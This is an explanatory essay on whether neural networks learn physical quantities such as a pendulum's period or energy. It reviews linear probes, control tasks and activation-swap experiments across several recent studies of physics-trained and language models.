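Some methods can also identify nonlinearly mixed components by how each one changes over time, as Hyvärinen describes in *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers. These methods suit a pendulum's angle better than its length, because the length stays constant within a recording. Yao and colleagues likewise distinguish their work on constant parameters from methods for variables that change.

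### Counting variables in a video

In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to find a system's state variables, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, from video alone.

They first trained a network to predict the next frames of a video, and took from its middle a vector of 64 numbers for each moment. If the system has d state variables, these vectors should lie on a d-dimensional surface inside the 64-dimensional space. To estimate d, they used a method by Levina and Bickel that looks at the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours. On a line, a neighbourhood of twice the radius contains twice as many points. On a flat surface it contains four times as many, and in four dimensions 16 times. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

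$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$$

averaged over many points. A further autoencoder then compressed the 64 numbers to the chosen number of state variables.

The appendix to an earlier version, Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, compares the estimates with the known answers and with four other estimators applied to the same vectors:

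| System | Known number | Levina–Bickel | Four other estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.05 |
| Circle moving on a circular path | 2 | 2.19 | 2.66 to 6.33 |
| Spiral wave in a chemical reaction | 2 | 2.16 | 2.34 to 3.08 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.33 to 5.00 |
| Swing stick (a desk ornament with two arms) | 4 | 4.89 | 3.15 to 4.80 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.00 to 5.15 |

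The single pendulum's number is clearly right. But the Levina–Bickel estimates for the last three systems all round to 5, while the true numbers are 4, 4 and 6. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory where most of the work took place, called 4.7 "close enough" for the double pendulum, whose true number is 4, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues judge the Levina–Bickel method robust and accurate on all six systems. Both judgements depend on already knowing the true numbers.

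This matters for the systems without known equations, where nobody can check the estimates. These were 8 variables for an air dancer (a fabric figure kept waving by a fan), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for the flames in a fireplace video. Since the error was as large as 0.9 on systems with four to six variables, I would read 24 as a sign that the flames are much more complicated than a pendulum, not as an exact count. *Physics informed discovery of state variables* criticizes the method for relying on an estimator that does not account for physical principles.

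The number of state variables can mathematically be inferred from a much poorer recording than a video. *Revealing system dimension from single-variable time series* (Börner, Haehne and colleagues, 2023) shows that measurements of just one of the variables can be enough, although success in practice depends on the sampling and on numerical limits.

The number also depends on what the videos show. All 1,200 simulated videos of the single pendulum show the same half-metre rod. If the rod's length had varied from video to video, the correct count would have been 3. The count of 2 excludes the length because it was constant, and excludes the energy and the period because they follow from the angle and the angular velocity.

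### Were the variables an alternative physics?

Chen and colleagues tried to interpret the four variables they obtained for the double pendulum. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. They compared the other two with velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations, but nothing matched well. In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published alongside their paper, Kramer notes that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to work out what they mean.

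When the researchers restarted the program, the number of variables stayed the same, but the variables themselves were different each time. Columbia Engineering announced this under the headline "Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics" and concluded that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. That is true in the weak sense that any invertible change of variables gives an equally complete description, regardless of what a network learns. Nothing in the training favoured a particular description, so we should expect different starting weights to lead to different variables. An alternative physics in any stronger sense would have to make different predictions. If the networks all predict the same motion, their variables are translations of one another, as (κ, b) and (T, τ) are.

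Some of the same researchers later built a network that learned different variables because they added a preference for smoothness. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, found that the original variables often jumped from one frame to the next, even though the pendulum moved smoothly. They added a penalty on large jumps. Because a network could avoid jumps by squeezing all its values into a small region, they also added a term that spreads the values out. The new variables changed smoothly. The penalty doesn't involve angles or velocities, so it still doesn't single out the physicist's variables, but it makes the learned ones usable for calculations.

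### The period is the same in any variables

Huang and colleagues then trained another network to give the rate of change of the smooth variables V at every point, dV/dt = F̂(V). They looked for a point where F̂ is zero, which for a pendulum means hanging still. Near that point the motion is almost linear, and its natural frequency can be calculated from the slopes of F̂.

This works although nobody knows what the variables stand for, because the frequency doesn't depend on them. In small swings, with time in units of √(L/g), the angle θ changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −θ. The point (θ, v) therefore goes round a circle once in 2π units of time. Now replace θ and v with the mixtures r = θ + v and s = θ − v. Their rates of change are

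$$\frac{dr}{dt} = v - \theta = -s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = v + \theta = r$$

and the point (r, s) also goes round a circle once in 2π units of time. The same holds for nonlinear changes of variables and for wide swings, because, as in the network of Lusch and colleagues, any variables that describe the state completely return to their original values exactly when the pendulum does.

The period, like the number of state variables, therefore does not depend on which variables the network learns. Any accurate learned description of the motion determines the period in seconds. It does not determine the energy, because the motion is equally compatible with the energy and its square. It also does not determine the length L in metres, because the timing depends on g and L only through their ratio.

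Huang and colleagues warn that the learned F̂ is only an approximation and that conclusions drawn from it need to be verified. They calculated the frequency after training, from the slopes of F̂ at the point of rest, so no unit in the network had to store it.

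## What do probes find in networks without a narrow middle layer?

A researcher can plot the latent variables of a bottleneck one by one. But most networks have no bottleneck, and a single layer may have thousands of units. Any weighted sum of their activations could encode the period, so researchers use a linear probe to look for such a sum.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose a layer has m units, and we run recordings of many pendulums with known periods through the trained network. The probe estimates each period from the layer's activations h:

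$$\hat T = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_mh_m + c$$

A computer chooses the weights w and the constant c that minimize the total squared error, without changing the network. Researchers keep the formula simple because a flexible probe could calculate the period itself from other information in the layer. It is less clear that networks store physical quantities in this linear form. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) points out that the evidence for linear encoding comes largely from language models, and that researchers have hardly explored it in models trained on physical systems.

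A high R² can have several causes besides the network having learned the period. One is that the probe has too many weights. With 256 units and 200 pendulums, it has 257 adjustable constants and can usually fit any 200 numbers exactly, including made-up ones. We therefore have to calculate R² on held-out pendulums, which weren't used to fit the probe. New stretches of the recordings used for fitting aren't enough, because the probe could identify each pendulum and output the period it was fitted to.

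Hewitt and Liang measured this kind of memorizing in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They fitted probes to a language model to identify each word's part of speech, then fitted probes to predict labels assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. A linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the random one, which it could learn only by memorizing each word's label. The difference, 26 points, is the probe's selectivity.

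For pendulums, the equivalent is to swap periods between whole recordings, so that every moment of a recording gets the same wrong period. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise shuffled labels by whole sequences. In a task about odd and even counts, probes trained on the shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while those trained on the true labels scored at least 99.97 per cent.

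High selectivity can't show that the network has added anything, because a probe fitted to the raw recordings could be highly selective too. It may still be a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to be. The control score also depends on the network, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the score dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights.

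To find out what training contributed, we need to fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same design and to the raw input. If the period is just as easy to read there, the trained layer's R² is no evidence of learning. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites the general reason: a sufficiently flexible probe can recover anything that can be computed from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. A low score shows that this layer doesn't hold the quantity in linear form, but the layer may hold it in another form, or another layer may hold it.

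### Why it is easy to read off the energy

Many networks receive the pendulum's angle θ and velocity v as input. With time in units of √(L/g), the energy is ½v² + 1 − cos θ, which is a simple function of the input.

A linear probe for energy fails on the raw input. A bob at 30° to the left has the same energy as one at 30° to the right with the same speed, and a linear function of θ can give both the same value only if it ignores θ. The same goes for v. If the states are spread evenly around zero, R² is 0. A researcher who then finds an R² near 1 in a hidden layer could easily conclude that the network has worked out the energy.

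But a linear probe can predict the energy from just four untrained units that replace negative totals with zero. If the units receive θ, −θ, v and −v, the first two activations add up to |θ| and the other two to |v|. When θ and v are spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, a linear probe on these units has an R² of 0.94. A wide layer with random weights contains many similar nonlinear functions of θ and v, which a probe can combine into an even better fit. The raw-input control should therefore include a few simple functions of the input, such as v² and cos θ, which here give an R² of exactly 1.

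Probe results also depend on the form of the layer. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) read a pendulum's energy with an R² of 1.00 from a network that received the full state. They got an R² of about 0.003 from a layer of only two units that stored the state itself, even though the state determines the energy exactly.

If all the pendulums have the same length, the period can also be calculated from a single state. A probe is more informative when calculating the quantity requires states from several moments. A spring's frequency is one such quantity, because a single position and velocity are compatible with any frequency.

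### Twenty-five transformers and a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, trained small transformers on spring oscillators. A transformer is the type of network used in today's language models. It computes a vector of activations for each input in a sequence, and its attention layers let each vector use information from earlier ones.

The researchers simulated 5,000 springs without friction and recorded the position and velocity of each one 65 times. The periods ranged from 1.6 to 8 seconds. The time step was constant within a recording but varied between recordings, from almost zero to a full period. The researchers used 25 networks, with one to five layers and hidden vectors of 2 to 32 numbers. Each network had to predict the next state from the states so far.

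How might a network do this? Kantamneni and colleagues compared three standard numerical methods. If s = (x, v) is the present state and ω the angular frequency, the spring's law of motion is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = As, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -\omega^2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each method needs a different quantity that is neither input nor output:

- A linear multistep method adds up several earlier states and their rates of change, and needs AΔt, where Δt is the time step.
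- A Taylor expansion adds correction terms of the form (AΔt)ʲ/j! to the present state. The probes looked for (AΔt)³.
- The matrix exponential method multiplies the present state by one matrix, e^(AΔt), which gives the next state exactly, however long the step.

The networks did not have to contain any of these. In a preliminary experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues gave 25 transformers sequences of number pairs x and y = wx, with w fixed within each sequence, and had them predict y for a new x. Given one pair, x₁ and y₁, and a new number x₂, one can divide y₁ by x₁ to get w and multiply by x₂, or divide x₂ by x₁ and multiply by y₁ without ever computing w. Larger networks usually encoded w, often linearly, and smaller ones often did not. When the researchers tried to set the stored w to 0.5, the output changed as intended in 4 of the 25 networks, partly as intended in 5, and not as intended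 in 16.

### What the update matrix contains

The matrix in the third method is easy to write out for a spring:

$$e^{A\Delta t} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t \\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t \end{pmatrix}$$

Take a spring with a period of 2 seconds, so that ω = π, and a time step of 0.25 seconds. Each step then covers 45° of the cycle:

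$$e^{A\Delta t} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.707 & 0.225 \\ -2.221 & 0.707 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the mass starts at rest at x = 1, the matrix gives a position of 0.707 and a velocity of −2.221 after one step. After eight steps, the mass is back where it started.

The period can be recovered from the diagonal, whose entries are both cos(2πΔt/T):

$$T = \frac{2\pi\Delta t}{\arccos 0.707} = \frac{2\pi \times 0.25}{0.785} = 2\ \text{s}$$

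Calculating the period from the diagonal requires Δt, which the network doesn't receive, and assumes that the step is shorter than half a cycle. A step of seven eighths of a cycle has the same diagonal, but its upper-right entry is negative. The other two entries give the period without Δt, since the square root of the ratio of their sizes, √(2.221/0.225), is π, the angular frequency.

So a network that stores this matrix has enough information to determine the period, but doesn't store the period separately. In these data, the step is equally likely to be any fraction of the cycle, whatever the period. Each entry of the matrix therefore averages zero for springs of any given period, and no weighted sum of the entries rises or falls with the period on average. If a layer held exactly these four numbers, a linear probe for the period would have an R² of 0.

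### How well each method fits the networks

Kantamneni and colleagues used four criteria. They fitted probes to read each method's quantity from the activations, and checked whether networks that encoded the quantity better also predicted better. They then reversed the probes to see how much of a layer's variance the quantity could explain. Finally, they replaced the layer's activations with the values that the reversed probe computed from the quantity alone, and ran the rest of the network to get a prediction. In each cell below, the first number is for springs without friction and the second is for springs with friction.

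| Criterion | AΔt (multistep) | (AΔt)³ (Taylor) | e^(AΔt) (matrix exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest R² of a probe | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation of encoding with accuracy | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Largest share of a layer's variance explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Share of networks that still beat guessing after replacement | 0.44 / none given | 0.44 / none given | 0.72 / none given |

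Without friction, the update matrix, a matrix exponential, scores best on every criterion. When the researchers replaced the networks' activations with ones computed from this matrix, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than always predicting the average. That is a weak test, but the errors were also about ten times smaller than with the other two quantities. The researchers then recomputed the matrix for a different time step or frequency before inserting it, and the predictions again followed the altered values more closely than with the other two.

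The networks could produce the lower scores for AΔt and (AΔt)³ without using the corresponding methods, because both quantities appear in the series that defines the matrix exponential and so partly follow from it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by constructing artificial activations from the update matrix alone. Probes for AΔt and (AΔt)³ scored nearly as well on these as on the networks' real activations.

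The paper does not report a probe on an untrained network or on the raw input. That matters less here than it would for energy, because the matrix takes at least two states to compute and the interventions provide separate evidence. A bigger gap is that the list of methods was short. For a spring without friction, each position follows from the two before it:

$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega\Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1}$$

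The velocities obey the same rule. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) starts from an exact rule of this type when it analyses what a single attention layer computes for an oscillator. A network that used the rule would need to store only the cosine. It would do well on the last two criteria in the table, because the cosine is part of the update matrix and the matrix would explain everything the layer stored. But a probe could then read only the matrix's diagonal, since the cosine does not determine the sign of the sine. That isn't enough for an R² of 0.84, so the network with the best encoding must store more than the cosine, though we can't conclude this about the other 24.

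Replacing the stored matrix with that of a slower spring makes the predicted oscillation slower. In this sense, some of the networks use information about the period. But as with SciNet's latent variable, we can't tell from the experiment whether the matrix represents the period or the ratio of stiffness to mass.

### When friction is added

With friction, the results were much weaker. Even together, the three quantities explained less than a quarter of the variance in any layer. The 2024 preprint *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* suggests three reasons in its appendix. The networks may use a method that isn't on the list. The motion dies away, so later predictions need less precision. And the matrices have more entries that vary from spring to spring. The time steps were also shorter, at most a thirteenth of a cycle, which makes the approximate methods nearly as good as the exact one and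 so harder to tell apart.

In an experiment in the same appendix, transformers trained only on oscillating springs could also forecast springs with so much friction that the mass creeps back to rest without oscillating. Such a spring has no period, so whatever the networks computed from its earlier states can't have depended on one. An update matrix exists in both cases, though the probes give little direct evidence that the networks used it for springs with friction.

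When a real pendulum swings widely, no single matrix updates its angle and velocity, because the restoring force is not proportional to the angle. A network would need another method, such as using the coordinates of Lusch and colleagues, in which every time step is a rotation by ωΔt. Kantamneni and colleagues mention such coordinates as a way to extend their analysis but do not try them.

### Energy in a language model

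The transformers in that study trained only on springs. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, looked for physical quantities in a network trained on text. The first version of their paper covered coupled springs and coupled pendulums, but the 2026 revision concentrates on springs. Its main subject is Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights and 5,120 activations per position in each layer.

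The researchers simulated three masses in a row, joined by two springs, and wrote the positions out as text, one state every 0.1 seconds. The model received up to 1,024 states and continued the series for 32 more. At each step it received the true positions of the first two masses and predicted the position of the third. The researchers did not adjust its weights for the task. Its forecasts improved with a longer history, as they had for the pendulums in the first version, although errors were larger for the pendulums because their motion was chaotic.

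For each layer, Song and colleagues calculated the correlation between every activation and the system's total energy, and reported the 30 highest. These correlations were weak in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end. They grew gradually with the length of the history. Random values on the same scale as the energy did not produce comparable correlations. The strongest correlations were with the Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy), and their peak was higher in larger Qwen3 models. Two other families of language models, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, had quite different patterns across their layers, so the peak in the middle isn't general.

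The researchers also compared 20 successful forecasts with 20 failed ones. The correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian were higher when the forecast succeeded, while those with the position of the third mass were higher when it failed. The researchers acknowledge that in most of the failures the model's output collapsed to a nearly constant number, so the difference may reflect that collapse more than the physics.

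### The best 30 of 5,120

The highest correlations among thousands of units will look impressive even if none of the units has anything to do with energy. These chance correlations tend to be higher when there are fewer independent values of the energy. Without friction, the energy is constant within a run, so 20 runs supply only 20 values, however many time steps each run has.

Suppose that 5,120 unrelated units each keep a roughly constant activation within a run. By chance, their correlations with 20 energies typically come to about 0.23, and the best 30 would all exceed roughly 0.59. If only a quarter of a unit's variance lies between runs and the rest within them, these figures halve. (Real units are not independent of one another, so the exact numbers would differ.)

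The random-value control must, like the energy, stay constant within each run. If each run gets one random value, the control will show chance correlations of the same size as the energy's. If every time step gets a new one, 20 runs of 32 steps contain 640 different values, and the 30 strongest correlations would exceed only about 0.11. The energy would then correlate much more strongly than the control even if no unit tracked it. Song and colleagues describe their control as arbitrary values drawn at the same scale as the energy, which fits either procedure. They note that a quantity that is constant in time naturally has a lower correlation than one that varies, and they use this to explain why total energy separated successes from failures less clearly.

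A held-out test would settle much of this. It would use half of the runs to choose the 30 units and the other half to calculate their correlations.

Energy is also a problematic target because the model received only positions, and these don't determine the energy. The masses and the stiffness of the springs varied between runs, and doubling every mass and every stiffness doubles the energy without changing the motion. No unit could therefore track energy exactly across runs, and a unit that correlates with it might be responding to the width of the oscillations. The system's two natural frequencies would be a better target because they depend only on ratios of stiffness to mass, and the positions do determine them. The study correlates activations with energies, positions and velocities, but not with these frequencies.

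Kinetic and potential energy do vary within a run, so having only 20 values is less of a problem for them. For all the quantities, Song and colleagues also checked whether the correlated units affect the forecast. They calculated how much the model's probability for the digits of its answer would change if an activation were scaled slightly up or down. They then grouped the units by correlation and fitted a line to see whether groups with higher correlations also had more influence.

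In the middle layers, they did when the forecast succeeded, but the slope was close to zero when it failed. This suggests that the correlated units are involved in the calculation. But a unit can influence the forecast because it carries, say, the position of a mass, and correlate with the kinetic energy only as a side effect. A more direct test would be to change the energy value stored in the units and see how the forecast changes. Song and colleagues did not attempt this in the revised version, arguing that it is unclear how to construct a direction along which to change a continuous physical quantity.

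### A model trained on fluids

The research group Polymathic AI trained Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights, on 19 kinds of physics simulation, from astrophysics to acoustics. Walrus is a foundation model, which means it was trained on a broad range of data so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined how Walrus represents one of the simplest of these simulations, a two-dimensional flow in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices.

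They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, which turned its 2,816 activations into 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time. To find out which features had a physical meaning, they compared each with the flow's enstrophy, which is the square of the local spin added up over the whole area. A two-dimensional fluid conserves enstrophy if it has no friction, but friction makes enstrophy decline, much as damping makes a pendulum lose energy.

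In one simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the enstrophy. To set a threshold for significance, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and took the 99th percentile of the resulting correlations, which was 0.30. Well over a thousand features exceeded this threshold, about 10 per cent of the total according to the paper's text or 6 per cent according to a caption. They conclude that enstrophy does not distinguish the features very well.

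The shuffling may explain why so many features passed. Nothing stirs the fluid in these simulations, so the enstrophy can only fall. Ranking the time steps by enstrophy therefore reverses their order, and any feature whose activation fades during the simulation will correlate with it. Shuffling removes this trend, which makes the threshold too easy to pass. A feature with a correlation of 0.85 could be tracking the enstrophy, the sharpness of the boundaries between the layers or just the age of the flow. To tell these apart, one would need flows with the same enstrophy at different ages, as with the pendulums of equal period.

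Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also mapped where in the fluid each feature was active. At time step 15, some features were active in the channels between the boundaries and others on one side of a boundary, and the same features marked similar regions in two simulations with different viscosity. At later steps, this agreement disappeared. A feature's pattern could change completely from one snapshot to the next, and vortices of similar shape did not activate the same features.

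Walrus's single-step forecasts looked almost perfect to the eye, although they contained too much fine structure. The network may therefore represent the physics in a form that these features don't capture. The physics may be spread over many weakly active features, or be in a layer the study didn't examine. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether the patterns broke down because of how Walrus represents the flow or because of how the sparse autoencoder divides up its activations.

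## Does a network use an invariant that it contains?

A probe can recover a pendulum's energy from a network even when the network's task doesn't require it. It therefore helps to work out which tasks are impossible without an invariant before asking whether a network uses one.

### Which predictions need an invariant?

Take a pendulum of known length, with time in units of √(L/g). If its angle is θ and the angle changes at the rate v, then a short time Δt later, to a good approximation,

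$$v' = v - \Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \Delta t\,v'$$

Neither the energy nor the period appears in this rule. A bob at rest at 60° moves to 59.5° in 0.1 units of time, and repeating the step gives every later position. A network could calculate the energy from θ and v, but the result would add no new information.

Now suppose that the pendulum's length is unknown and the network must predict the position at a distant time from past positions alone. *What Is a Macrostate?* assigns two histories to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* proves that if a set of internal states predicts as well as the complete history, none of them can combine histories from different causal states.

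Pendulums A and C in the table of equal periods above both start from rest at 5°, but A is 1 metre long and C is 0.868 metres. Ten seconds after release, A is almost back where it started, while C is on the other side at −2.9°. A network that predicts both angles correctly must therefore contain something that depends on the length or the period. As with SciNet, it could use the length and amplitude together instead of the period.

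Whether a network uses the period also depends on how far ahead it has to predict. Suppose a camera records the one-metre pendulum every 0.02 seconds. A network could predict the next position by extending a straight line through the last two, with an error of at most 0.4 per cent of the amplitude, so learning the period would hardly lower its loss. Sixteen steps ahead, the error of the same method reaches about half the amplitude, so learning the period would lower the loss much more.

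*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated world where a robot finger pushes objects. The networks predict compressed versions of future pictures. In one comparison, a linear probe for the object's velocity had an R² of 0.40 when the network predicted only the next picture, and 0.78 when it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead. The objects also differed in stiffness, which affects the force on the finger but hardly affects the motion. A probe for stiffness had an R² of −0.01 in a network that received touch readings but predicted only pictures, and 0.43 in one that predicted touch readings without receiving them. A hidden layer can therefore lack a quantity in linear form when the task doesn't require it, even if the input contains good evidence of it.

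### Swapping in another pendulum's energy

Liao and Cao studied networks that receive a system's state and predict the next one. In their preprint of July 2026, they tested whether the prediction depends on the energy that a probe can read. Their intervention is a donor swap:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Fit a linear probe for the energy to a hidden layer. Dividing the probe's weights by their overall length gives a direction û.
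3. Choose two states from the data, a target s and a donor s′, and compute their activations h(s) and h(s′).
4. Replace the target's reading along û with the donor's, and leave everything at right angles to û alone:

$$\tilde h = h(s) + \big[\hat u\cdot h(s') - \hat u\cdot h(s)\big]\,\hat u$$

5. Run the rest of the network and record how much the output changes.
6. Repeat this for many pairs, and correlate the change in output with the difference in energy between donor and target.

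For example, suppose a layer has two units and û is (0.6, 0.8). Target activations of (1, 2) give a reading of 2.2, and donor activations of (3, 1) give 2.6. The swap changes the target's activations to (1.24, 2.32), which also give a reading of 2.6.

The correlation in the last step, τ, is close to 1 if the output rises reliably with the inserted energy. Liao and Cao calculated τ for two outputs. The first was a coordinate of the network's own prediction of the next state. The second came from a small new head that they attached to the frozen layer and trained to output a quantity that the invariant determines, such as the pendulum's turning angle.

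| System | Invariant | R² of the probe | τ for the next state | τ for the new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, simple network | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Pendulum, recurrent network | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Circuit with coil and capacitor | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Body attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
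| Wave on a line of 32 points | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Kepler orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Fluid, Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Poseidon-B is a model with 158 million weights that other researchers had trained to forecast physical fields. Liao and Cao tested it on 512 simulated flows.

They conclude that these networks contain the invariant but don't use it to predict the next state. They argue, as the step-by-step rule suggests, that the present state is enough for this prediction, so the energy is redundant. The recurrent network and the transformer receive several past states instead of one, but that doesn't make the energy more necessary. On this view, whether a network uses an invariant depends on its training objective, and a probe can't reveal whether it does.

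The preprint doesn't explain why the sizes in the last column vary. The body attracted to a centre and the Kepler orbit obey the same inverse-square law, yet τ for angular momentum is 1.00 for one and 0.35 for the other.

### What does a correlation of zero mean?

The table would show the same zeros even if the swap had completely changed the network's prediction. Suppose we replaced the pendulum's entire state with the donor's, so that the network predicted the donor's next state. If high-energy donors in the data are as likely to be moving left as right, the predicted angle and velocity would fall as often as they rose, and their correlation with the energy would be zero.

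This argument also applies to the other rows if their data are similarly balanced, because none of the invariants in the table changes when every position and velocity changes sign. Liao and Cao make nearly the same point about the next-state result: "it is measuring how much the invariant already leaks into the output coordinates".

Measuring the size of the change, whatever its sign, and comparing it with the effect of a random direction would be more informative. Predicting the exact output would be better still. If the target bob is at the bottom with Ē = 0.5 and the donor has Ē = 1, a network that calculated the bob's speed from its energy should now predict a step 41 per cent longer. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) shows how decisive such a test can be. It tested ten transformers that carry out a series of actions step by step. When the researchers replaced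 the whole state with one from another run, every later state and output matched that run exactly, in all 237 cases for each model.

The high values in the last column of the table have a different problem, because the head that produces them is not part of the original network. Liao and Cao trained it to output something that follows from the energy, on a layer from which a probe reads the energy almost perfectly, so we should expect its output to depend on the energy. The head gives the reading a use, as a heater does when it turns a thermometer into a thermostat, but that doesn't show that the original network met Harding's condition of use. The result does fit Liao and Cao's view that the objective determines use, and it confirms that a swap can affect an output.

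It also doesn't show that training on the next state contributed anything. The appendix describes two controls, a probe fitted to shuffled energies and a swap along a random direction, but no untrained network. Layers with random weights can make the energy easy to read, as the four-unit example in the previous section shows. A head trained on such a layer would depend on the energy too.

A swap along one direction can also miss information that a network uses. Suppose one unit stores the energy exactly and another stores it with a little noise. The probe will rely on the exact copy, but the rest of the network may rely on the noisy one, and then the swap has no effect. Liao and Cao found signs of such duplication. For pendulum networks with a head for the invariant, τ fell from 0.70 with 16 hidden units to 0.19 with 64, although the probe's R² was 0.98 for both.

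They reply that the effects they report are lower bounds. This supports the high values but not the zeros. As a further check on the pendulum's zero, they swapped sets of 5 and 16 directions and found slopes no different from those for random directions. But a slope, like a correlation, averages out rises and falls, so this check has the same weakness as the original test.

In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) remove from one layer of a forecasting model all linear information about whether a wave's frequency is high or low. They then run the altered model and repeat the removal at the next layer, in case the information has reappeared there. This method doesn't depend on finding the right direction, and in a pendulum network it could remove linearly encoded duplicates that a single swap leaves in place.

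### Two numbers that don't fit, and a test on twelve networks

The table gives an R² of 0.99 for the energy of the wave, but according to the text of the preprint, that value comes from a network trained on the invariant. In the network trained to predict the next state, R² was only 0.13. This network barely contained the energy in linear form, so the wave is not an example of a quantity that a network contains but doesn't use. Liao and Cao reasonably take the low value as further evidence that the objective matters, but the value also undercuts their statement that every system in the comparison had an R² of at least 0.8.

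They also report a τ of −1.02 for the total momentum of two masses joined by a spring. They define τ as a correlation, which can't be lower than −1, and elsewhere give −0.69 for the same system. The −1.02 may be a slope, which has no such limit. Momentum's strong effect is easier to explain. Unlike energy, momentum changes sign when the velocities do, so rises and falls in the predicted velocities don't cancel.

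Liao and Cao compare the −1.02 with a value of +0.60 for a different output, the inverse hyperbolic sine of the momentum. They argue that only the algebra of the output changed. But the first value is for the network's own prediction and the second is for a new head trained on a function of the momentum, so the new head alone could account for the difference.

In the preprint's last experiment, which concerns performance on unfamiliar data, Liao and Cao compared twelve networks on a task that offers a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant invariant from every network with an R² of 1.00. Six of the networks relied on the shortcut, and their accuracy fell to 0.14 on data where it no longer worked, while the other six scored 1.00. The gap between the two kinds of τ was about −0.13 for the networks that failed and 0.66 for those that succeeded, and it correlated with accuracy at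 0.97 across all twelve.

This is good evidence that R² can hide an important difference between networks. The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the twelve networks form two groups, and any measure that separates the groups will give a correlation close to 1. Nobody has yet shown that the gap can rank networks that differ only in degree.

### When the forecast does depend on the frequency

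An oscillation of unknown frequency is a fairer test, because a network can't continue it correctly for long without some equivalent of the period. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, gave nine forecasting models the past values of such oscillations and of other series. They generated pairs of histories that differed in a single parameter, such as the frequency or the slope of a trend. They then compared the change in the forecast, Δŷ, with the true change in what followed, Δy:

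$$u = \frac{\Delta\hat y\cdot\Delta y}{\Delta y\cdot\Delta y}$$

Each change is a list of numbers, one for each future moment, with the list's average subtracted. The score u is 1 if the forecast changes by the right amount in the direction of the true change, 0 if it doesn't change along that direction, and negative if it changes in the opposite direction.

The models generally contained the information they needed, but much of it had no effect on their forecasts. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter, a linear probe came within 5 per cent of a reference estimate, although the reference had the advantage of starting from the correct equation. But the median response of the forecasts was only 0.46 of the reference's, and in three models a change in the slope of a trend moved the forecast the wrong way.

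Yang and colleagues then calculated, for each input, the small edit to a hidden layer that would produce the correct change in the forecast. These edits worked well, but changing the parameter in the input often moved the hidden layer in a different direction. The later layers could produce the right response when given the right activations, but the earlier layers didn't supply them. Yang and colleagues therefore caution that a successful edit does not show that the model naturally uses the edited direction.

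The opposite mismatch also occurs. In the simulated world of Tan and colleagues, drag slows a gliding object at a rate that varies between objects. A linear probe read the drag from one network much less accurately than the observations allowed, yet the glides that the network forecast got shorter as drag increased, at 1.04 times the true rate. In another network, trained on extra targets related to drag, the probe was almost perfect, but the forecast glides got longer as drag increased.

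### Correcting the energy of an imagined pendulum

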